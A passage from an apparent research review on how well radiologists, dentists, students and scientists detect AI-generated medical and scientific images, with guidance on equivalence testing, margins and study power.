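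### Putting the burden of proof on the null claim

An equivalence test starts by assuming that readers can detect the fakes well enough to matter. *Understanding Equivalence and Noninferiority Test* describes this as reversing the usual hypotheses, so that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that there is no difference. This gives researchers who want to show that experts can't tell a reason to run a large study, because a small one will almost certainly fail to show it.

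*Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* (Chen, Petrick and Sahiner, 2012) develops the procedure for comparing two imaging methods with several readers. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the largest difference in AUC that would not matter, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The paper shows that this amounts to two one-sided tests, one in each direction.

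A real-or-fake test can use the same procedure with the readers' average AUC in place of one method and 0.5 in place of the other:

t(upper) = (0.5 + δ − AUC) / SE

t(lower) = (AUC − 0.5 + δ) / SE

SE is the standard error, which accounts for chance variation in both readers and items. The value 0.5 is known and adds no uncertainty, unlike the measured performance of a second imaging method. Each t must exceed the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Equivalently, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. A stricter version tests each side at the 2.5% level and uses the 95% interval. Chen, Petrick and Sahiner recommend always reporting the interval, so that people who would have chosen a different margin can draw their own conclusions.

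### How much skill is too little to matter

The margin should depend on what people will do if the test succeeds. Suppose a journal might end its visual checks for AI-made figures because experts supposedly can't recognize them. The table shows what the journal might lose by ending them, assuming the equal-variance model and checkers who query 5% of real figures.

| True AUC of the checkers | Fakes they would catch per 100 |
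|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 18 |

Checkers who guess would catch five fakes in 100 by querying 5% of all figures. An upper limit of 0.60 therefore means the journal is willing to risk giving up checkers who would catch ten. If a fabricated figure could influence how doctors treat patients, ten may be too many to miss, and the journal should set a lower limit. If the figures are decorative, it could accept a higher one.

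The same limit can be too lenient for screening whole collections. A reader with an AUC of 0.60 and a neutral criterion labels about 57% of fakes and 43% of real items as fake, which is nearly useless for deciding about one image. But a data curator could have such a reader judge 200 records from a suspect collection and 200 known to be real. If the whole suspect collection were synthetic, the difference between 57% and 43% would usually be large enough to reveal it.

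Researchers need to set the margin before they see any results, preferably in a public registration. The 90% interval for the eight radiologists ends at about 0.61. A researcher who had already seen that interval could choose a limit of 0.62 and announce that the radiologists had failed to detect the fakes.

The lower limit matters too, because an AUC well below 0.5 also shows that readers can see a difference. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) discusses cases in which people judge AI-generated faces to be real more often than genuine photographs. One study in Ramos's review found that language instructors had only a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations. Claiming that people can't see any difference therefore requires both limits, while the upper limit is enough to claim that untrained readers won't catch fakes.

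### The eight readers and the limit of 0.60

The eight radiologists averaged 0.55 with a standard error of 0.037, which gives a 90% interval of about 0.49 to 0.61. With equivalence limits of 0.40 and 0.60, the equivalence test fails because the interval extends past the upper limit. The test against the lower limit succeeds (t = 4.1), but the test against the upper limit does not (t = 1.35, p = 0.09). The study has therefore shown neither that radiologists can detect the fakes nor that their skill is too small to matter.

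Hillis and Schartz say researchers want to avoid this situation, where a result is nonsignificant but its interval still includes effects large enough to be important. They also pass on the advice that calculating power after a study adds nothing once the interval is known. Power is useful beforehand, when researchers can still change the number of readers and items.

A study has an 80% chance of passing the upper test if the true AUC is about 2.5 standard errors below the limit. With a limit of 0.60, the standard error can be as large as about 0.040 if the radiologists are really guessing, but only about 0.020 if their true AUC is 0.55. The example study was large enough for the first case, where it had about an 85% chance of passing the upper test, but not for the second, where it had only about a 38% chance. If a study must pass the tests at both limits, it needs a standard error of about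 0.034 to have an 80% chance when the radiologists are really guessing.

Reducing the standard error to 0.020 would take roughly 220 fakes and 220 real X-rays with eight readers, or 165 of each with 16 readers, under the same assumptions about variation as before. Forced-choice tests also need more than 100 choices. A study of Li and colleagues' physicians would need about 155 choices to have an 80% chance of ruling out an accuracy of 60% if their true accuracy were 50%, and about 430 if it were 54%. These numbers assume independent choices, so a real study would need more.

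One recent study did run an equivalence test. In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) built a program that imitates students learning to write code. They asked 71 people, from beginners to professionals, to watch code being written step by step and say whether a student or an AI had written it. The participants were right in 52.8% of 852 judgments, with a d′ of 0.15. The researchers called differences within ±0.3 negligible, and the equivalence test was significant (p = 0.038).

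In terms of AUC, that margin runs from about 0.42 to 0.58, so it is slightly stricter than the one in the example. But the standard error of 0.087 is what one would get by treating all 852 answers as independent, and each person gave about 12 of them. If allowing for differences between people and between items increased the standard error by a tenth, the test would fail. The 90% interval for d′, about 0.01 to 0.29, also lies just above zero, which suggests that the participants did slightly better than guessing, even though the test puts their skill within the margin.

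### Better than chance, but still no safeguard

An average above chance is equally easy to overinterpret, because a large enough study will find a significant difference however small the skill is. The 56.1% accuracy in Stockner and colleagues' meta-analysis corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59 for readers with a neutral criterion. Such readers would wrongly flag 44% of real faces. With a criterion strict enough to flag only 5% of real faces, they would catch about 9% of the fakes. Stockner and colleagues advise caution about the practical relevance of their result.

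The justified conclusion depends on where the interval lies relative to 0.5 and the upper limit. These examples use 90% intervals and an upper limit of 0.60.

| Interval for the average AUC | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.61 | The study is inconclusive |
| 0.47 to 0.56 | Any skill the average reader has is too small to matter |
| 0.52 to 0.58 | The average reader has some skill, but too little to matter |
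| 0.54 to 0.68 | The average reader has some skill, and it may be enough to matter |

Even the last row doesn't show that experts are a safeguard. That claim needs its own minimum standard, chosen in advance. A hospital might require radiologists to catch at least half of the fakes while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of real scans, which would take an AUC of about 0.88 under the equal-variance model. The researchers would have to show that the interval for sensitivity lies entirely above 50% and the interval for the false-alarm rate entirely below 5%. They would also have to test readers who haven't been warned about fakes, using sets that contain few of them, because the safeguard would have to work under those conditions.

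### The average reader and the best one

All these tests concern the average reader. The claim that "no radiologist can tell" is much stronger, because the average can be near 0.5 even if one reader is excellent. If a study finds no excellent readers among eight, up to 31% of similar readers could still be excellent (the upper 95% confidence limit). To bring that limit below 5%, a study would have to find none among 59 readers.

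However, when several readers are tested, the best one may beat chance by luck. The best of the five physicians in Li and colleagues' study chose correctly in 13 of 20 pairs. If all five had been guessing, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would do that well. In *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images* (2023), eight experts judged pictures from a camera that patients swallow. One classified 58.2% of 262 images correctly, with an interval of 52% to 64%. Taken alone, a score that high has a p-value of about 0.01, but multiplying by eight to account for the number of experts raises it to about 0.08.

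A high score also tends to overstate the skill of the person who got it. The best of the eight radiologists in the example had an AUC of 0.63. By the earlier estimates, only about a quarter of the differences between the radiologists' scores would persist on new items, so the best guess for that radiologist's true AUC is about 0.57.

The remedy is to test the reader again on new items, with the analysis decided in advance and no feedback on the first set. If the true AUC is 0.63, about 55 fakes and 55 real items would give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 0.5. If it is 0.57, the retest would need about 200 of each for the same chance. A few of the other readers should judge the same new items, because a high score could just mean that the new set is easy. Some of the fakes should come from a different generator, in case the reader has learned to recognize only one program's flaws.

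Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using a different test to choose promising readers. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues recruited 36 "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognizing human faces. The super-recognizers outperformed a typical sample by 15% at telling AI-generated faces from real ones, and motivated control participants by 7%. The researchers had not chosen them for their scores on AI faces, so luck on that test can't explain their selection.

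Some people do seem to be good at detecting AI faces. *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2026) linked this ability to a general skill at recognizing objects. Intelligence and technology training did not help, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026). Future studies could test whether object recognition also predicts which radiologists can spot a fake X-ray. Asking radiologists how good they are may be less informative. In the capsule endoscopy test, the expert with 58% accuracy generally found the task easy, while another with 57% found it harder.

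### What a panel can do

A hospital or journal could also ask several people to judge a suspicious item and combine their answers. If five readers are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority vote will be right 68% of the time. A panel can therefore be useful even if no member is much use alone, so an equivalence test on the average reader doesn't rule out a useful panel.

The voting rule greatly affects a panel's results. Suppose four independent readers each had the chest radiologists' overall rates, catching 45% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 7.6% of the real films. If one reader were enough to flag an image, the panel would catch 91% of the fakes but flag 27% of the real films. If at least three had to flag it, the panel would catch 24% of the fakes and flag only 0.2% of the real films. Researchers who try several rules and report only the best one make the same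 mistake as those who report only the best reader.

Real readers often make the same mistakes. All eight experts in the capsule endoscopy test judged the same generated image to be real and the same real image to be generated. No voting rule could have corrected those answers. A study should therefore measure a panel's performance directly instead of calculating it from the members' individual scores. It should also include several panels, because a single panel, whatever its size, gives only one verdict per item and counts as one reader.

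## What radiologists and other clinicians have detected

Clinicians who know that a set of images contains fakes have usually classified 60% to 80% of the images correctly. This was better than guessing in nearly every test, and a few readers scored around 90% in some tests. The results vary so much because the tests used different images, generators, scoring methods and readers.

### Seventeen radiologists and ChatGPT's X-rays

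Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract of Mickael Tordjman's three-phase study, which ran from April to August 2025. In the first phase, 17 radiologists from six countries assessed the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and diagnosed each one. They didn't know the study's purpose, or that GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made half of the images. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven (41%) said that some of the X-rays were AI-generated.

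With so few readers, the share of similar radiologists who would notice could be anywhere from 18% to 67%. These radiologists also had 77 chances to notice a fake. A radiologist who sees one fake in a month of ordinary work would presumably be much less likely to suspect anything.

In the second phase, the radiologists learned what the study was about and sorted the X-rays into real and generated. They were right 75% of the time on average (95% interval 68% to 81%), and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. The study used 264 images, 110 of them in the third phase. The second phase must therefore have reused the 154 from the first, and seeing them again may have helped the radiologists.

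The third phase used 110 new chest X-rays. Half came from RoentGen, an image generator that Stanford researchers built for chest X-rays. The radiologists' average accuracy was 70%, not significantly different from the 75% for GPT-4o's images (p = 0.07). RSNA's press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of the radiologists' individual scores, but the abstract gives it as the confidence interval for the average, so the individual scores probably varied more.

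The abstract reports overall accuracy but doesn't give sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes the team as saying that one in five generated X-rays went undetected. If that is the average miss rate, the radiologists must also have called about 30% of the real X-rays fake. But the figure could instead mean that most of the radiologists missed one fake in five.

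The researchers made comparisons using t-tests and McNemar's test, which compares two sets of yes-or-no results on the same images. Neither test accounts for random variation in the choice of both readers and images. This hardly affects the conclusion that the radiologists beat guessing, but it makes the comparison between the two generators less certain. The two image sets also showed different body parts, and the radiologists had seen only one of the sets before.

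Four AI models did the same task. On GPT-4o's images, GPT-4o itself scored 85% and GPT-5, also from OpenAI, scored 83%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%. According to Hall, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so it may have had some advantage with its own output, but it still scored higher than the average radiologist on the RoentGen images. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

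The radiologists most often mentioned overly smooth bones whose dense outer layer was the same thickness throughout (47% of cases). They also mentioned uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman said that the fakes "often look too perfect", with very straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures that often broke only one side of the bone. These cues are useful leads, but each helps only if it is rarer in real X-rays. A healthy young patient may also have smooth bones and a straight spine. The researchers acknowledged that updates to the model might remove these patterns.

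### One hundred and eighty-two radiologists and 30 images

Cronshaw and Williams tested 182 radiologists, far more readers than any other study, but used only 20 fakes and ten real images. The radiologists caught 75.0% of the fakes and called 16.6% of the real images fake, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88 under the equal-variance model. They were about equally confident in their answers on fakes and real images (3.50 and 3.56 on a five-point scale).

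AuntMinnie reports that accuracy on fake images (75.0%) did not differ significantly from accuracy on real ones (83.4%; p = 0.19). The test presumably allowed for variation between images, because the same difference across more than 5,000 independent answers would have been highly significant.

The radiologists correctly sorted 91% of X-rays and 88% of ultrasound images, but only 77% of MRI and 70% of CT images. AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.015 for these differences but calls them nonsignificant, perhaps because the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the eight most convincing fakes, six were CT images and two were MRI images. The three most convincing were head CTs, with detection rates of 24%, 43% and 59%.

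CT and MRI fakes may have been harder to detect than fake X-rays because the generator makes single images, so the radiologists couldn't compare neighboring slices as they would at work. An X-ray is normally a single image. But the 20 fakes were divided among four types of scan, with only a few of each, so a handful of unusually good fake head CTs could account for much of the difference.

### Sixteen radiologists and a vote

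Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes Tell the Truth*, tracked radiologists' eye movements with a method they call GazeVal. Sixteen radiologists described any disease they saw in 60 chest X-rays, without knowing that RoentGen had made half of them. About ten days later, they judged whether each image was real. *GazeVaLM* (2026), which describes a dataset with the same design, adds that at this second stage the radiologists knew some images were fake but not how many.

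According to the paper's table, the radiologists on average caught 74% of the fakes and called 14% of the real X-rays fake. The share of fakes caught varied widely between radiologists, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The paper's text gives different figures, a sensitivity of 81.1% and a specificity of 79.2%, but both pairs imply an accuracy of about 80% and an AUC of 0.88 or 0.89.

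When the researchers took a vote among all 16 radiologists, accuracy rose to 96.7%, or 58 of the 60 images. The abstract gives almost the same figure, 96.6%, for the generated images alone. The researchers conclude that radiologists can "easily" tell real from synthetic, but this describes the panel much better than its members, who missed a quarter of the fakes. The result also comes from a single panel, far larger than any hospital is likely to convene over one X-ray. Still, the radiologists' mistakes differed enough for a vote to correct most of them.

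The first reading suggests how unsuspecting radiologists would interpret the fakes. The radiologists' descriptions matched the original patient's report for 59% of the fakes and 55% of the real X-rays, a difference that was not significant. The fakes therefore conveyed the intended disease about as well as the real images did. The radiologists spent about 30 seconds diagnosing each image and looked at about 86% of it. When deciding whether an image was real, they spent less than nine seconds and looked at 76% of it. Even with more time, a radiologist making a diagnosis may miss a clue that they would notice when looking for fakes.

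### Dentists who were often unsure

In *PanoDiff-SR* (Jain, Neves de Freitas and colleagues, 2025), six dentists judged 100 real and 100 generated panoramic X-rays, which show all the teeth and both jaws. They saw each image for 12 seconds, including loading time, and chose one of five answers from "definitely real" to "definitely fake". Their average accuracy was 68.5%, which the paper describes as much closer to chance than the roughly 78% to 82% in earlier tests of dental images from generative adversarial networks (GANs).

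The scoring explains most of that gap. Jain and colleagues gave partial credit for uncertainty, so answering "probably fake" for a fake image counted as three-quarters of a correct answer. They also published how often each dentist gave each answer. If "probably fake" and "definitely fake" both count as calling an image fake, the dentists caught 80% of the fakes and flagged 25% of the real X-rays. The corresponding rates in one of the earlier GAN studies were 78.2% and 17.5%, so the newer fakes were at most slightly harder to tell from real images.

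The dentists' average AUC, calculated from their ratings, was 0.83. One experienced dentist, who had an AUC of 0.89, judged 87 of the fake X-rays and only 12 of the real ones to be fake. The paper's scoring gave this dentist an accuracy of 66% because they almost never answered "definitely fake" and were unsure about a third of the real images.

The dentists missed some of the differences between the real and fake images. Software that the researchers trained to tell them apart was right 97.5% of the time. One visible clue was metal, which has a sharp edge in a real panoramic X-ray and may cast a blurred "ghost" elsewhere in the picture. In the fakes, metal objects had smoother edges.

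### Breast MRI with and without contrast

Doctors often inject a contrast agent before a breast MRI to make tumors stand out. Zhou, Arefan and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images*, trained a program to predict the contrast image from a scan taken before the injection. Two breast radiology fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, rated how synthetic 130 real and 130 generated images looked. Their AUCs for telling the two apart were 0.787 and 0.775.

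The fellows' descriptions of the tumors' shape, margins and internal brightness did not differ significantly between real and generated images. The researchers suggest that flaws outside the breast could have revealed some fakes, but they did not study what the fellows had noticed. Each real image also had a generated counterpart from the same patient, which may have helped the fellows tell them apart. The result is good evidence that these images contained visible clues, but a test of two trainees can't establish how well breast radiologists in general would find them.

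### What the earlier GAN tests found

*Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (2021) is an early example of a fairly large study whose conclusion was stronger than its data. Ten radiologists judged 150 real CT slices and 150 generated by a GAN, and were right 59.4% of the time. They correctly identified 51.9% of the fakes, a rate the paper calls specificity because it counts "real" as the positive answer. That rate was not significantly different from 50%, and the paper concludes that the generated images were indistinguishable from real ones.

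But the radiologists called only 33.2% of the real slices fake. That rate and the share of fakes they caught give an AUC of about 0.63, a modest ability to tell the images apart. The radiologists caught 77% of the fakes showing where the chest meets the abdomen, compared with 42% to 60% of those showing other parts of the body with the same type of contrast setting. The usual signs of a fake were blood vessels with odd courses or widths, especially in the liver.

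The 2023 chest X-ray test, *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, is harder to interpret because the sensitivity and specificity values in its text are reversed in its tables, and it defines neither term. Swapping the two values doesn't change d′ or the equal-variance AUC. Six radiologists, two of them residents, judged one set of 200 images that included diseased lungs and another of 200 normal chests. The AUC was about 0.75 for the first set and 0.77 for the second.

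Almost no reader in the study scored near these averages. In the first set, three readers scored between 46% and 57%, while the other three scored 73.5%, 89.5% and 91%. In the second, three scored between 50% and 53% and three between 83% and 91%. The paper nevertheless concludes that the radiologists could not distinguish synthetic X-rays from real ones. One reader rose from 48% in the first set to 90.5% in the second, perhaps after finding a clue, and another fell from 73.5% to 50.5%.

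### Comparing the results

In the table, "fake" is the positive answer. The AUCs for the dental and breast MRI tests come from readers' ratings. The others are rougher estimates from the equal-variance model, which treats each group's average rates as if they came from one reader. For Tordjman's two sets, the table gives the lowest AUC that fits the reported accuracy.

| Test | Readers | Fake and real items | Generator | Prevalence | Warning | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | AUC |
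|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body CT, 2021 | 10 radiologists | 150 and 150 | GAN | 50% | Yes | 52% | 33% | 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays with disease, 2023 | 6 radiologists | 100 and 100 | GAN | 50% | Yes, number of fakes not given | 57% or 78% | 23% or 43% | 0.75 |
| Normal chest X-rays, 2023 | The same 6 | 100 and 100 | GAN | 50% | Yes, number of fakes not given | 65% or 75% | 25% or 35% | 0.77 |
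| GazeVal chest X-rays, 2025 | 16 radiologists | 30 and 30 | RoentGen | 50% | Yes, after an unwarned reading | 74% | 14% | 0.89 |
| Dental X-rays, 2025 | 6 dentists | 100 and 100 | PanoDiff-SR | 50% | Yes | 80% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Tordjman, various X-rays, 2026 | 17 radiologists | 77 and 77 | GPT-4o | 50% | Yes, after an unwarned reading | – | – | At least 0.83 |
| Tordjman, chest X-rays, 2026 | The same 17 | 55 and 55 | RoentGen | 50% | Yes | – | – | At least 0.77 |
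| Cronshaw and Williams, several scan types, 2026 | 182 radiologists | 20 and 10 | Tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 67% | Yes | 75% | 17% | 0.88 |
| Breast MRI, 2026 | 2 radiology fellows | 130 and 130 | Image-to-image GAN | 50% | Yes | – | – | 0.78 |

These AUCs don't reliably rank the readers by skill. The radiologists in the body CT test may have been just as skilled as those in GazeVal but had a harder task. Their fakes were single slices of normal bodies, made by a GAN trained on nearly 12,000 scans from the same hospital as the real slices. GazeVal's fakes were chest X-rays generated from written reports, many of them describing disease, and a generator has more chances to make a visible mistake in such images.

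Results differ even between tests of the same generator. Radiologists sorted about 80% of the images correctly in GazeVal and 70% in Tordjman's RoentGen set. GazeVal's fakes should have been harder to spot, because a radiologist had removed the least realistic ones before the researchers drew 30 at random. Seven of GazeVal's 16 readers specialized in heart and chest imaging, and all 16 had seen the images before, which may have helped. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since each study had fewer than 20 readers and fewer than 60 fakes.

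DuMont Schütte and colleagues found that image size can also change the result, and so can viewing conditions. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*, one radiologist judged nodules under two viewing conditions. Sensitivity was similar, at 60% and 56%, but the false-alarm rates were 28% and 44% respectively, so d′ fell from 0.84 to 0.30.

Some tests have found less evidence of detection than those in the table. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated the realism of 30 real brain MRI images and 150 generated by five AI methods, and gave the real ones only marginally higher scores. Physicians shown pairs of PET scans, one real and one from a physics simulation, picked the real one in 54 of 100 pairs.

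The test of colon polyp images compared an older GAN directly with newer diffusion models, and clinicians caught far fewer of the newer models' fakes. This is better evidence that fakes have improved than comparisons between rows of the table, where the AUCs are mostly higher in the later tests. Newer generators have clearly changed who can make fakes and what those fakes can show. The 2021 team needed thousands of scans and more than a month of computing to produce normal CT slices, whereas by 2025 anyone could ask ChatGPT for a medical image of a broken hand.

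The newer image models that Wang and colleagues tested deceived radiologists more often than GPT-4o appears to have. But the radiologists in Wang's study had an AUC of 0.82, close to the minimum for Tordjman's group, so much of the difference may come from how readily each group called an image fake.

The highest AUCs in the table, 0.88 and 0.89, come from readers who had been warned about fakes and from sets in which at least half of the images were fake, so they don't show that radiologists would reliably catch fakes in routine work. The fake images were also entirely AI-generated, and the CT-GAN experiment showed that altered scans can be much harder to recognize.

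### Years of experience and specialty

Long experience doesn't seem to help much. Neither Tordjman nor Cronshaw and Williams found a link between years in practice and accuracy. With 17 readers, Tordjman could have detected only a fairly strong link, since a correlation would need to reach about 0.48 to be significant. Cronshaw and Williams tested 182 radiologists, which makes a strong link unlikely, at least for the 30 images the radiologists saw.

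Experience may instead affect how readily radiologists call a slice fake. In the body CT test, those with more than ten years of experience caught significantly fewer fakes than those with five to ten years (47% versus 56%), but they also called fewer real slices fake (28% versus 35%). The two groups were almost equally able to tell fake slices from real ones (d′ of 0.52 and 0.54).

Two studies do offer weak evidence that experience helps. In the first set of the 2023 chest X-ray test, the odds of a correct answer were 6.65 times as high for the three more experienced readers as for the other three. In the second set, the ratio was 1.67, with an interval from 0.33 to 8.42. The paper suggests that experienced readers were better at noticing implausible disease, which was absent from the normal chests in the second set. That is possible, but the reader who improved from 48% to 90.5% belonged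 to the less experienced group.

The three dentists with more than 15 years of experience had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the three with less than 10. The difference was significant when Jain and colleagues combined each group's answers and treated only the images as a sample (p = 0.0002), but not when they compared the dentists themselves (p = 0.20). They concluded that the advantage held across these images but was not established for dentists in general.

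The evidence that a matching specialty helps is more consistent, since specialists did better in Tordjman's study, in Cronshaw and Williams's and in the test of retinal photographs. Specialists have probably seen more normal variation in the body part they work on, so they can better judge what looks implausible. But these studies compared clinicians with each other, not with laypeople, so they can't show how much of the ability to spot fakes comes from medical training.

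Years of experience make little difference, perhaps because ordinary practice doesn't teach radiologists what fakes look like. In the body CT test, two radiologists with more than ten years of experience studied the typical flaws in other fakes and then judged the same 300 images again. Their sensitivity rose from 47% to 62% while their false-alarm rate stayed at about 27%, so they had become better at telling the images apart, not just more inclined to call images fake. The paper reports a smaller gain because it compares their new sensitivity with the old average of all ten readers. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images twice.

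*Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* found a similar improvement among nine cardiologists who judged maps of blood flow in the heart muscle. None had heard of GANs before the test, and on average they did no better than guessing on their first attempt. Their accuracy was about 20% higher on their second attempt.

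## What scientists and other experts have detected

Researchers have tested scientists less often than clinicians, and the results vary more. Students with experience of microscope images of tissue recognized most fake kidney images, but established researchers who judged AI-altered figures from biomedical papers did no better than guessing.

### Mouse kidneys and 816 students

For *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate stained microscope images of mouse kidneys. They trained one version on three real images and another on 15. In an online survey, 816 people each judged eight real images and eight fakes, four from each version, without knowing how many were fake. Participants could label an image genuine or AI-generated, or skip it. The researchers counted skipped images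 (1.7%) as errors.

Most participants were undergraduates at German universities. The researchers classed as experts the 526 who said they were familiar with tissue images, and the other 290 as naive. The expert group got 69.3% of the images right and the naive group 54.5%. The table's rates for the two kinds of fake come from the paper's odds ratios, and its AUCs come from the equal-variance model.

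| Participants | Real images called fake | Fakes caught, 3 training images | Fakes caught, 15 training images | All fakes caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 without experience | 46% | 62% | 49% | 55% | 0.56 |
| 526 with experience | 31% | 76% | 63% | 69% | 0.76 |

The word "experts" in the title is misleading, because the experienced participants were students who had seen tissue images before, not pathologists. Hartung and colleagues expected pathologists and experienced researchers to do better. "Fail to reliably detect" is fair, since even the experienced students were wrong about nearly a third of the images. If one image in 100 were fake, only about 2% of the images these students called fake would be fake.

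But these students could see a difference. Their AUC of 0.76 is about the same as that of the six radiologists in the 2023 chest X-ray test. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, a post recommending the study to other biologists, Prosee (2024) therefore goes too far in writing that "even experts can no longer distinguish" the images. Ralf Mrowka, who led the study, summarized it more accurately in heise online's *AI-generated tissue images*, saying that experience helps people recognize fakes but that they still miss a significant proportion.

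Experience mattered even on the more convincing fakes, which came from the version trained on 15 images. Inexperienced students called 49% of these fakes and 46% of the real images fake, so they were practically guessing. Hartung and colleagues point out that a paper often combines several techniques, so its reviewers may not be experts in the one that supposedly produced a fake image. Such reviewers may perform more like the inexperienced students than the experienced ones.

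The study had so many participants that a different sample of them would hardly change the averages, but different images could change them much more because everyone judged the same 16. If the participants' errors were as closely correlated as in the invented eight-reader example, the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.76 would be roughly 0.62 to 0.90, and recruiting more students would barely narrow it. The paper's interval for the experienced group's sensitivity, 68% to 71%, was calculated as if every answer were independent. The generators had also trained on all eight real images, so some fakes may have closely resembled them.

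Ten of the experienced students classified all 16 images correctly, and nobody in the other group did. If the experienced students had all been equally skilled, one would expect fewer than two perfect scores, so some of them were probably much better than average.

Participants answered faster when they were right (a median of 7.0 seconds) than when they were wrong (7.7 seconds). The experienced students were more accurate but slightly slower overall, so a difference in speed between the groups doesn't explain this. The gap between their right and wrong answers was also larger (7.1 and 8.1 seconds). The researchers explain the pattern with a standard model of decisions, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to choose. If an image offers only weak evidence, they take longer and are more likely to choose wrongly. An experimenter could therefore use slow answers to identify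 hard images, but a difference of a second is too small to show which individual answers are wrong.

Pathologists and biologists scored lower in an older test, *nucleAIzer* (2020). They looked at two sheets of 64 cropped microscope images, half of them synthetic, knowing only that some were fake. Their accuracy in recognizing the fakes averaged about 57% and ranged from 42% to 73%. Their skill can't be compared with the German students' from these scores, because the images were different and small crops probably contain fewer clues.

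### A survey of 250 scientists

In 2025 a group of materials scientists surveyed 250 colleagues about electron microscope images and similar pictures of nanomaterials, whose structures are too small to see with an ordinary microscope. According to Chemistry World, the idea came from Nadiia Davydiuk, a doctoral researcher in Dresden. She had made fake images with AI to show her group leader, Quinn Besford, what was possible, and neither he nor a colleague in Melbourne could tell them from real ones.

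CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), a Hamburg research cluster that includes one of the survey's authors, reports that each participant saw either a real image or an AI-generated version of it, and could answer "real", "fake" or "unsure". Chemistry World describes six pairs of images, which is compatible with this account if each scientist saw one image from each pair. It concludes that telling the real and AI-generated images apart was "essentially impossible, even for experts". The cluster says more cautiously that scientists couldn't tell real images from most of the fakes.

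Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, reports that the experts' accuracy was 40% to 51% and calls this indistinguishable from chance. But guessing no longer gives 50% when people can also answer "unsure". If a fifth of the scientists chose "unsure" and these answers counted as not correct, guessing by the rest would give an overall accuracy of 40%. An overall accuracy of 51% would then mean that 64% of those who gave a verdict were right. We therefore can't conclude from the accuracy figures that the scientists were guessing without knowing how many were unsure.

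Having each scientist judge only one image from each pair prevents them from comparing the fake with its original. The answers about a pair also come from different people, so a simple interval correctly allows for differences between scientists. The experimenter can estimate how well scientists as a group distinguish the two images by comparing the share who call the fake image fake with the share who call the real one fake.

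The estimate would still be rough. If half of the 250 saw each version, the difference between the two shares would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Even if 56% of scientists would call the fake image fake and only 44% would say the same of the real one, the survey would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. Six pairs are also too few to represent all the images somebody could fake.

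One answer per person also can't show whether anyone is good at the task. If one scientist in ten always recognized the fake and the others guessed, about 55% of the answers would be right, but 250 people could also get that score by guessing. The experimenter would have to show each person many images to find the scientists who can recognize fakes.

### Reviewers and altered western blots

A western blot shows whether samples contain a certain protein, and roughly how much, as a row of dark bands. Western blots are common evidence in biomedical papers and a frequent target of fraud. The best human test so far is in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 52 real images from 16 published studies, of western blots and of tumors grown under the skin of laboratory animals. They asked ChatGPT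 Images 2.0 to change each image so that it appeared to show the opposite result, for example by reversing the trend in a protein's level. This usually took five to ten attempts, and the researchers discarded the failed ones.

The readers were 24 researchers in urology, oncology and molecular biology, all with doctorates and more than five years' experience. All were active peer reviewers who knew these kinds of images well, but they had no practice or training in spotting forgeries. They called 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the real ones fake. Their average accuracy was 50.5%.

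This result comes closer than most null results to showing that experts can't tell the difference. The readers' scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, which gives a 90% interval for their average of about 48% to 53%. That interval accounts only for differences between readers. If including differences between images doubled the standard error, the interval would still end at about 55%, below the accuracy of about 57% that corresponds to an AUC of 0.60. However, Luo and colleagues didn't set a margin in advance, and they acknowledge that a proper analysis would need a multi-reader, multi-case method.

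The readers differed widely in how readily they called an image altered. The standard deviation was 19 points for sensitivity and 18 for specificity, but accuracy varied much less. This is possible only if readers who caught more altered images also tended to flag more real ones. The figures imply a correlation of about −0.7 between sensitivity and specificity. Being more suspicious or more trusting did not help readers tell altered images from real ones.

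The experiment depends on the published images being genuine. Hartung and colleagues cite estimates that between 0.6% and 8.6% of biomedical papers contain duplicated or suspect images. A few of the "real" images could therefore have been manipulated by hand, though probably not enough to change the result.

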